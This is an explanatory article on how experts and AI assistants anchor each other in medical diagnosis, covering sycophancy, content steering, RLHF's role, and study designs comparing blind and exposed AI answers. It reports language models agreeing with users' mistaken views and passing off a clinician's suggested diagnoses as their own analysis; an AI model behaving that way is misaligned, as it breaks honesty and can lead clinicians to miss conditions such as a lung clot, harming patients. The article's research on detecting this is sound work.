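# How expert users and AI assistants anchor each other, and how to study it

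## What it means for an expert and an AI assistant to anchor each other

When an expert consults an AI assistant, each can influence the other's judgement. The expert usually explains what they already think, which can pull the assistant's answer toward the expert's view. The answer can then move the expert toward a new conclusion or make them more committed to the old one. Psychologists call it anchoring when an early piece of information gets more weight in a later judgement than the evidence warrants. The assistants discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply by continuing the text of a conversation.

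Most of the experiments concern medical diagnosis, where researchers can check an answer against a confirmed disease. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave clinicians an assistant built on GPT-4 and noted that clinicians may anchor on the AI's response when they see it first, and that the AI may anchor on the clinician's input when the clinician goes first.

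### A second opinion on a breathless patient

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman with long-standing heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her pulse is fast, her oxygen level is low, her lungs sound clear and one calf is more swollen than the other. She had a knee operation three weeks ago. The physician suspects that her heart failure has worsened, types the findings into an AI assistant, adds that this looks like her heart failure again, and asks for a second opinion. The assistant returns a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible causes ranked by likelihood. It ranks heart failure first and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, fourth. The patient does have a clot, but the physician reads the top line, starts treatment for heart failure and orders no scan.

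The physician is anchored before opening the assistant. Heart failure is in the patient's record and explains breathlessness well, so the swollen calf and the recent operation get less attention than they should. The same thing seems to happen in real emergency departments. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) found that when the triage note mentioned heart failure, physicians tested breathless heart-failure patients for lung clots less often and took longer to do so.

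The physician's first answer then influences the assistant's reply through the message. If the physician had pasted in only the findings, the assistant might well have ranked the clot first, since the operation, the calf and the clear lungs all point toward it. A reply based on the case alone is the model's blind answer, which nobody in this emergency department ever sees. The physician sees the exposed answer, which the assistant wrote after the physician mentioned suspecting heart failure.

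Finally, the list changes what the physician does next, though the diagnosis remains heart failure. A lingering doubt about the calf might have led to a scan, but the doubt fades once the assistant, seemingly a separate source, gives the same answer. A researcher who counted only changed diagnoses would find no influence from the assistant.

### Five terms, and where each applies

In the classic account of anchoring, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, typically by too little. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked subjects what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects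 for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence started with 8 and 512 when it started with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result upward, but by far too little. The physician's early impression is similar to the students' partial product.

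Unlike a number on a wheel, however, a diagnosis has some bearing on the question. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a suggested disease may work through confirmation bias, in which the clinician looks for evidence that supports the idea and discounts the rest. They want researchers to separate this from anchoring because the remedies differ. Considering several starting hypotheses may be enough to counter an anchor, but confirmation bias may require a deliberate search for contrary evidence. They also point out that an anchor can help, since a clinician who starts from the known frequency of a disease tends to estimate its probability better. Either mechanism, or both, may be at work in the heart-failure case, and an observer cannot tell which from the missing scan alone.

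*Premature closure* means settling on a diagnosis before gathering or considering enough information. It differs from anchoring, which means giving too much weight to an early impression. A physician could lean too heavily on heart failure and still order the scan. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* that premature closure results from physicians' confidence in an early, biased hypothesis and is not a bias in its own right. On that reading, the physician skipped the scan because the patient's history of heart failure had already made them confident in that diagnosis.

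*Automation bias* is over-reliance on automated advice, so that its errors become the user's errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which includes omission and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. The physician arguably makes both, by treating the condition at the top of the list and not investigating a low-ranked clot. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as clinicians accepting the system's guidance and no longer searching for confirmatory evidence, which is close to premature closure. But the physician in the case was leaning toward heart failure without a machine's advice, so a clearer example of automation bias would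 be a physician who suspected a clot and dropped the idea after reading the assistant's list.

The remaining two terms describe the model. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, so one instance of agreement does not establish it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified, because affirming a correct claim is helpful. If the assistant had opened by telling the physician that they were right about the heart failure when the findings pointed elsewhere, the reply would have been visibly sycophantic. The physician could at least have noticed the agreement and discounted it.

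*Content steering* is harder to notice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* for cases in which a model repeats diagnoses or next steps that the clinician supplied and presents them as part of its own analysis. Only content that the model would not have produced alone counts as steering, whether or not it is correct.

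In the heart-failure case, the assistant produces a ranked list with reasons, as it would have done if the physician had given no opinion, and the physician's diagnosis is at the top. The assistant never says that it agrees. Asking for an independent analysis does not help much. Lopez and colleagues told their models to conduct their own analysis, and steering still occurred. Everett and colleagues told theirs to disregard the clinician's earlier input, yet all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

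### Why a user's opinion moves a language model

An AI assistant can anchor on a physician's opinion partly because a language model computes its reply from the whole text of the conversation, which includes the opinion alongside the pulse and the oxygen level. The format doesn't mark the measurements as evidence and the opinion as a guess. Asking about the best treatment for this patient's heart failure conveys the physician's opinion just as well as stating the diagnosis explicitly.

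Small additions to a prompt can change an assistant's answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants on general-knowledge questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In another test, the researchers asked for analyses of famous poems and named the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the error, even though they could attribute the poems correctly. More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

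The other part comes from training. Developers commonly refine a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward. If raters prefer replies that match their opinions, the reward will partly reflect that preference. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 15,000 pairs of replies from one dataset of human preferences, which they scored on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

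Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a reward makes a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the idealised form of the training, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Take prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Under light training pressure, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing replies earn a higher reward on average than the correcting ones. Under heavy pressure the average is no longer a safe guide, because a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can dominate the result.

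The size of the shift also depends on how unsure the model was initially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 1 and that agreeing replies get 0.5 more reward than correcting ones. A model that would have endorsed the mistaken heart-failure diagnosis half the time will now endorse it about 62% of the time, while one that would have endorsed it 2% of the time will now do so about 3% of the time. This is a problem for second opinions because people tend to seek them when a case is uncertain.

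Raters' preference for agreement is less clear than the early work suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three preference datasets and measured how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a correct fact. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly below zero in another. These results weaken the claim that models learn to flatter people simply because raters prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that when the data contain many correct claims, raters may have good reason to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices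 may still learn to agree with users in general. The raters were crowdworkers, visitors to an open website and annotators in five countries, so the results don't show how physicians would rate an assistant that contradicted them.

### Why an expert's view deserves weight

An assistant that serves experts will often be right to agree with them. An experienced physician is right about heart failure more often than not, and has also seen the patient. The physician's suspicion may rest partly on details missing from the typed findings, such as how the patient breathes or how she looked at her last visit. The opinion is therefore evidence in its own right, and a model should take it into account. Lopez and colleagues found that sound clinical reasoning improved the models' diagnoses and that misleading reasoning often worsened them, though some of the improvement probably came from copying a list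 that contained the right answer.

The model is sometimes right to shift toward the expert's view. It should move as far as the expert's reliability justifies, but it usually has little evidence for judging that reliability. Deference works well in most cases, but it does harm when the expert is wrong, and a physician asks for a second opinion mainly to catch those occasional errors.

### What agreement is worth

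A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the assistant's independent agreement can matter. Suppose that when this physician suspects heart failure, the suspicion is right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that the assistant, working from the findings alone, ranks heart failure first in 80% of the cases where the physician is right and in 20% of those where the physician is wrong. Its agreement is then four times as likely when the physician is right as when the physician is wrong, so it raises the odds to 12 to 1 and the probability of heart failure from 75% to 92%.

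Now suppose the assistant sees the physician's opinion first, and this raises the two figures to 95% and 80%. Agreement is now only about 1.2 times as likely when the physician is right as when the physician is wrong, so it raises the probability that the physician is right from 75% to only 78%. The assistant also contradicts the physician in only one in five of the mistaken cases, down from four in five. The screen looks the same in both situations, with heart failure at the top of the list.

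Even the blind answer is not fully independent, because the assistant works from findings that the physician selected and described. People are also bad at allowing for this overlap. Tversky and Kahneman noted that consistent information makes people more confident even when it is consistent only because it is redundant. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of participants in each group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own differential. They scored better with the AI than without it, so some of that confidence was probably justified. But Lopez and colleagues note that a clinician who sees only a single list has little feedback about whether the model based its list on the case or on the opinion it was given.

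Good habits do not fully solve this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts two patterns of reliance, which are conceptual and not observed types of clinician. In the better one, the clinician forms a hypothesis before consulting the system, treats the output as one item of evidence and verifies any disagreement. The physician in the heart-failure case did form a hypothesis first, but there was no disagreement to verify, possibly because the physician had shared the hypothesis with the assistant. To find out whether the second opinion added anything, the physician would have needed a blind answer, given without knowledge of the hypothesis, which the conversation never produced.

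## Deciding what to measure

A researcher needs four answers to describe how an expert and a model influence each other. One of them is the blind answer that the physician in the heart-failure case never saw, which a researcher can obtain. In the labels below, E stands for the expert and M for the model, 0 marks an answer given without the other's view, and 1 marks an answer given with it.

| Label | Answer | In the heart-failure case |
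|---|---|---|
| E0 | The expert's first answer, before any output from the model | Heart failure |
| M0 | The model's blind answer, from the case alone | Possibly a clot, but nobody asked |
| M1 | The model's exposed answer, from the case and the expert's view | Heart failure first, clot fourth |
| E1 | The expert's final answer, after seeing the model's | Heart failure, no scan |

The case affects all four answers, because the expert and the model both work from the patient's findings. E0 affects M1 when the expert tells the model what they think, and M1 then affects E1. E0 also affects E1 directly, since people tend to stick with their earlier conclusions.

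E0 should not influence M0, but in ordinary use it does, because the physician chooses which findings to describe. A researcher can prevent this by giving the physician and the assistant the same vignette, a written patient case with fixed contents. However, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that tests of this kind can hide anchoring on early hypotheses. Someone who receives every finding at once never has to decide what to look for.

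The researcher must also choose what counts as an answer. If the model had put the clot first in its blind list and fourth in its exposed list, checking only whether the clot appeared would show no influence. Lopez and colleagues therefore scored both whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list and whether it came first, and they scored the recommended next steps separately. It is worth asking the expert for a probability along with the diagnosis, to capture changes in confidence.

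### Why agreement does not reveal direction

Suppose a hospital searches its logs and finds that the assistant usually lists the physician's suspected diagnosis first. The assistant may be copying the physician, or it may be independently reaching the same conclusion from the same findings.

A model's list of diagnoses can overlap substantially with a clinician's just because both are based on the same case. In the main experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list in 65.8% of runs before the models saw any clinician's view and in 93.5% afterward, so exposure accounts for a rise of about 28 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4o on cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the figure rose 71 points, from 8.3% to 79.4%. Measuring only the final agreement would suggest that the influence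 was stronger in the main experiment, even though the rise there was smaller.

The economist Charles Manski called the general form of this difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) considered a researcher who observes people's behaviour in a population and wants to know whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (2006) explained the name in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. A person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. However long they watched, an observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements, the image reflected them, or both responded to something else.

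A simplified version of the linear model in Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title shows why more data doesn't help. Let a person's expected behaviour be

y = β × (the group's average y) + γ × z,

where z is some circumstance that affects the behaviour directly, γ is the strength of that effect and β is the strength of social influence. If everyone in the group shares the same z, everyone's expected behaviour equals the group average, and the equation reduces to y = γz / (1 − β). Now take β = 0 and γ = 2, which means no social influence at all. The result is y = 2z. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, which means a good deal of influence, the result is again y = 2z. The two worlds produce identical data.

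An expert and a model may agree because one influenced the other or because both are responding to the same case. A conversation log records the order of events, so we know that the physician typed an opinion (E0) before the assistant replied (M1), and M1 cannot have caused E0. But the case could still explain why they agree. Ruling that out requires an intervention, such as giving the model the same case again without the physician's opinion.

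### Three effects

The *expert-to-model effect* is the difference between M1 and M0. A researcher can observe both for the same case, because a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the last one. But replies vary from run to run, so a single pair may differ by chance. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times.

The *model-to-expert effect* is the difference between E1 after a blind answer and E1 after a second look at the case without AI. The baseline is a second look rather than E0 because people also change their minds when they reread a case. The answer has to be blind because an exposed one already contains some of the expert's own opinion.

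The *loop effect* is the difference between E1 after an exposed answer and E1 after a blind one. It measures how the expert's conclusion changes when the model has seen their first opinion before answering.

In an invented example, 60% of physicians have the right diagnosis at first. This rises to 63% after a second look without AI, to 75% after a blind answer and to 67% after an exposed answer. The model-to-expert effect is 12 percentage points (75 − 63) and the loop effect is −8 (67 − 75). A before-and-after comparison of the physicians who saw an exposed answer would show a gain of 7 points. It would not show that 3 of those points came from the second look, or that a blind answer would have added 8 more.

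No researcher can observe all three versions of E1 in one physician on one case without the earlier attempts affecting the later ones. Manski calls this the selection problem. Researchers can observe only the outcome of the treatment each person received. They get around this by comparing randomly assigned groups, or by waiting some weeks before showing the same person the case again.

The loop effect can be positive. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, the models' lists included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average after the models saw a clinician's list that contained it, and 5.4 points less often after they saw one that did not. On those averages, the models' lists improve overall if more than about one in five clinicians' lists contain the correct diagnosis.

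That calculation makes exposure look better than it is for the clinician. A clinician who already had the right diagnosis gains little when the assistant repeats it, while one who missed it loses a chance to be corrected. A study should therefore report its effects separately for experts whose E0 was right and those whose E0 was wrong. A change from a wrong first answer to a right final one is a *rescue*, and the reverse is a *harmful switch*. Both can be common even when average accuracy stays flat, because they offset each other.

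### How far an expert moves

Psychologists who study advice usually ask for a number before and after the advice and calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A physician might put the chance of a clot at 20%, see the assistant's estimate of 70%, and settle on 35%. The physician has then moved 15 of the 50 points toward the assistant's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

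A weight of about 0.3 is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. Moving halfway would be sensible when two estimates are independent and equally good, so people generally take too little advice. One explanation, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that they anchor on their own first estimate. Another is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

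*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that an average of this measure can hide very different habits. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it fully while the rest ignore it. The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so it cannot show whether the assistant's agreement made a physician more confident.

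It also treats some reasonable judgements as mistakes. People occasionally move past the advice, which gives a weight above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows common practice and resets such values to 1. That makes sense for its task, estimating distances between cities, but suppose a patient has one of two equally common diseases, and two physicians with independent evidence put the chance of one of them at 70% and 80%. Together their evidence supports about 90%, more than either estimate. If the first physician moved to 90%, the weight would be 2, and resetting it to 1 would discard half of a justified change.

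The weight of advice also fails to detect the loop. Suppose the physician starts at 20% and moves three tenths of the way toward the assistant's answer. If the assistant answers 70% without seeing the physician's view, the physician ends at 35%. If seeing that view pulls the assistant down to 40%, the physician ends at 26%. The weight is 0.3 both times, although the loop has lowered the physician's final estimate of the chance of a clot by nine points. A study needs to report the assistant's answer as well as how far the expert moved toward it.

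### How far an expert should move

To identify anchoring, a researcher has to compare how far an opinion moved with how far the evidence justified moving it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, provides one standard for how far it should have moved.

Suppose a case has two possible diagnoses, equally likely at the outset. The expert and the model are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 such cases, both are right in 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They agree in 68 cases, and the expert is right in 64 of those, so agreement raises the chance that the expert is right from 80% to 94%.

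Now let the model ignore the case and copy the expert, either in a random half of cases or always.

| Model's behaviour | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance the expert is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers independently | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Copies half the time | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
| Always copies | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

When an expert's confidence rises from 80% to 94% after a model agrees, the increase is correct if the model reached its answer independently, but 14 points too large if the model always copies the expert. A researcher therefore needs to know how the model arrived at its answer before judging the expert's reaction.

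The model's own accuracy is 80% in every row, because the expert it copies is equally accurate. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore give all three models the same score. But copying removes disagreement. The expert makes 20 errors in 100 cases. The independent model contradicts 16 of them, the model that copies half the time contradicts 8, and the model that always copies contradicts none.

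An expert can become overconfident even when the model handles their opinion correctly. Suppose the expert puts the probability of heart failure at 80%, and the model combines that opinion with its own reading by Bayes' rule and reports 94%. If the expert treats the 94% as a separate assessment and combines it with their own 80%, they count their opinion twice and arrive at more than 98%. They will then expect to be wrong less than twice in 100 such cases, but will be wrong about six times.

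Experts seem to make errors of this kind. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an image-reading AI, and compared their judgements with a Bayesian standard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect, and they treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same image.

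The second mistake is more damaging. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only give the AI too little weight still benefit from it, but people who ignore the overlap can end up worse off than without it. In the experiment, the predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and hurt when it was uncertain. This AI answered blind, without having seen the radiologists' opinions. The 94% in the example is closer to a ceiling than to a typical figure, because an expert and a model who read the same findings will tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

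To set the standard, a researcher therefore needs E0 and M0 on the same set of cases with known diagnoses, because two accuracy figures alone don't show how often E0 and M0 are wrong together. Agarwal and colleagues got this from the readings that radiologists made without the AI.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

The example assumed that both sides were equally accurate, which is now far from true on some cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that has an AI model simulate a panel of physicians. The 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues describes the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The system or a physician read a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate model released each finding only on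 request. One member of the simulated panel was assigned to look for anchoring and propose tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these cases. General physicians using textbooks and the internet were right on 36%, and those without such help on 22%, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On a set of emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

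If the system is right on 83 cases in 100 and the physician on 36, the system must be right where the physician is wrong in at least 47 cases. The physician can be right where the system is wrong in at most 17, because the system makes only 17 errors. Even at that maximum, the system alone would be right in 64 cases. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system at least about 3.8 times as often as the physician, whether or not their errors are independent. If their errors were independent, the ratio would be nearly 9 to 1.

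On these cases, a physician who adopted the system's diagnosis at almost every disagreement would be doing the right thing, even though their weight of advice would be near 1 and might look like a clear case of automation bias. A physician with the usual weight of 0.3 would be rejecting correct diagnoses. Still, a physician who knows something the system doesn't may be right to overrule it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better when they had the patient's clinical history, which their AI lacked.

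Contaminating a better adviser also does more harm. If a model copies the expert in a random share of cases, its accuracy falls by that share multiplied by the difference between their accuracies, so it doesn't fall if they are equally accurate. If the model is right in 83% of cases and the physician in 36%, copying half the time lowers the model's accuracy to about 60%. The number of physician errors it could correct falls by at least 23 in every 100 cases, compared with 8 in the example with equal accuracy. The real loss might be smaller, because models probably defer more often when they are unsure, and they are more often wrong in those cases.

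The Microsoft study did not measure influence, because the physicians and the system worked separately. It gives rough equivalents of E0 and M0 but no M1 or E1. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The physicians were generalists, and 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. If a specialist were right on 80% of these cases, the system would deserve only slightly more weight than the specialist, and near-total deference to it would start to look like bias again.

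## Measuring how early experts commit without AI

The physician in the heart-failure case may have kept their diagnosis because the assistant agreed with it, or they might have kept it anyway. Nobody can tell which without knowing how often physicians abandon a wrong first diagnosis on their own, so a study of AI influence needs a baseline from experts working without AI.

The baseline also describes what the model is given. Lopez and colleagues found that models' lists tend to get worse after a wrong first answer (E0), so the harm from sharing an opinion depends partly on how often experts start out wrong. Premature closure is one common explanation for wrong first answers. A language model may also settle too early, but that would show up in its blind answer. Researchers have looked for premature closure in people by reviewing past errors, searching hospital records and timing readers.

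### Reviewing errors afterward

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in adult medicine from autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were harmed, including 33 who died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed all the factors that contributed to each error. Excluding seven cases in which nobody was at fault, they counted 548 factors, or nearly six per case. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

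A study that collects only errors leaves out every physician who stopped early and was right. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, avoided this problem by rating every session, whatever its outcome. They reviewed 70 simulated emergencies in which 25 newly qualified doctors treated a mannequin. Two assessors saw premature closure in 55 sessions (78.6%), and the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions had both. In one scenario, a patient became breathless after knee surgery because of a heart problem, the reverse of the invented case, so a doctor who jumped to heart failure would have closed early and been right.

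The assessors judged premature closure with two questionnaire items: whether the doctor had failed to consider a thorough differential, and whether the doctor tended to anchor on a salient feature early. Because the second item describes anchoring, it is unsurprising that anchoring and premature closure were associated in the results. Researchers need measures that don't overlap if they want to separate the two.

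Reviewers also tend to find more faults in reasoning when they know it led to a mistake. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) had 37 physicians read eight cases and pick out the biases from a list. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases in the half of the cases where the outcome implied a correct diagnosis, and 3.45 in the half where it implied an error. They also failed to agree on which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044.

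This makes it hard to know how much of Graber and colleagues' ranking reflects the physicians' reasoning and how much reflects what reviewers expect to see in a failed case. The assessors in the simulation agreed with each other much more, after training on definitions and practice sessions. But they knew the answers to the scenarios they watched, so hindsight could still have misled them even when they agreed.

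### Traces in hospital records

Researchers can study records of physicians' actions without a reviewer having to interpret the physicians' reasoning. Ly and colleagues used records of 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and only shortness of breath in the rest. The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for recorded differences in the patients' health.

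| | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Physician ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row matters most because it shows that clots were diagnosed within 30 days about equally often whether or not the entry mentioned heart failure. This suggests that the risk was similar and that physicians found some of the clots late. Ordering fewer tests would have been good medicine if nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot. On these figures, emergency physicians caught about 7% of the eventually diagnosed clots when the entry mentioned heart failure and about 21% when it did not.

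The difference between those two percentages depends on very few patients. Only about 4,400 visits had an entry that mentioned heart failure, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% corresponds to roughly two clots found in the emergency department, compared with about eleven at the other group's rate. The difference in testing is much more reliable because it involves hundreds of tests. The 30-day comparison also does not rule out a modest difference in risk, since its confidence interval runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher.

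Whether a patient's entry mentioned heart failure was also not random. Patients whose entry mentioned it had been ill with it for longer and had been admitted for it more often. Some may have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart was giving them trouble again, in which case what the patient said influenced the physician and the entry only recorded it. Ly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other factors.

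The records also lack the physician's first hypothesis. Martínez and Martínez raise the same objection to an experiment in which patients suggested a diagnosis to their physician. Unless researchers know what the physician suspected beforehand, they cannot tell whether the suggestion changed a first impression or prompted a search for supporting evidence.

### Timing people as they read

To observe premature closure directly, Al Essa and colleagues gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 vignettes based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each vignette had three versions: one with a distracting finding near the beginning, one with it near the end and one without it. Each student saw each case once, with four cases in each version. In one case, a patient with abdominal pain had liver cirrhosis, but he had also had an operation for prostate cancer five years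 earlier. The operation was the distracting finding, and the error it could prompt was a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer".

The history, the physical examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long the student spent on each. The researchers divided the time by the number of words because the cases differed in length.

Reading time can help distinguish between two ways a distracting finding could cause a wrong diagnosis. The student might accept the suggested disease and pay less attention to the rest of the case (premature closure), which would make them read faster. Or the finding might make two diagnoses compete, and the student would slow down to weigh them before choosing the wrong one. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations because the final answer is the same either way.

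| Distracting finding | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Errors matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Early | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Students read about 11% faster with an early distraction than with none, taking 87 seconds instead of 98 for a 200-word case. The change was largest on the physical examination screen, which came after the history. A late distraction did not change reading time significantly. These results suggest that competition was not the main cause of the early errors, since it should have slowed the students down.

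These results are weaker evidence for premature closure specifically. Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern, because a student who is only checking for supporting details can also read quickly. They also told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as fast as possible and remember that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged the behaviour they were looking for. They attribute premature closure to confidence in an early hypothesis, but they didn't ask the students how confident they were. We also can't tell from the averages whether the students who sped up were the ones who got the diagnosis wrong.

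What clinicians spend their time on may matter more than how long they take. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, researchers tracked residents' eyes as they read cases that came with a suggested diagnosis. Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion spent longer looking at the findings that pointed to the correct diagnosis, while those who failed to overturn it showed no such increase. The extra looking may have led residents to doubt the suggestion, or they may have looked longer because they already doubted it. Either way, the result helps explain why slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate, as Staal, Alsma and colleagues caution.

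### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Graber and colleagues concluded that premature closure is common and ignorance is rare. If so, the obvious remedy is to change how physicians reason. Proposals include training them to recognise biases, giving them checklists and having them reflect on the first diagnosis before accepting it. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* extends the bias explanation by cataloguing many biases that may interact within a single past case. It also records knowledge deficits and working conditions, but the method is still open to Zwaan and colleagues' objection that reviewers disagree about which biases are present.

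In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the student experiment, Norman (2026) doubts that the students were biased at all. To a student, the distracting finding is new clinical information, and a rational diagnostician should change their mind in response to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other findings make cirrhosis twice as likely as recurrent cancer, and that the distracting finding is three times as likely in a patient whose cancer has returned as in one with cirrhosis. The odds then shift from 2:1 in favor of cirrhosis to 3:2 in favor of cancer. A student who answers "cancer" is wrong about this patient but has reasoned correctly from the evidence.

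Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the finding comes first or last, so it can't explain any effect of position. In the experiment, accuracy was lower with an early distraction than with a late one, and the matching errors were slightly more common, but neither difference was statistically significant. The faster reading is harder to fit into Norman's account, because someone who weighs all the evidence has to read all of it. Still, the study provides much stronger evidence that distracting findings mislead students than that they mislead more when they come early.

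Norman also argues that there is little evidence that teaching people to recognise specific biases reduces diagnostic errors. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020) also reports that attempts to protect physicians by improving their reasoning have largely failed, and describes a trial of increasing their knowledge instead. Availability bias means judging a disease likely because it comes easily to mind, for instance after a similar case.

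Al Essa and colleagues' view is closer to Norman's than their title suggests. They think physicians can resist biasing information if they know which findings separate diseases that look alike. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* supports this. The researchers showed 62 residents a set of cases, then gave them new ones, four of which resembled the earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Residents who knew more about the distinguishing findings gave an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses out of four, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. The researchers did not assign residents' level of knowledge, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

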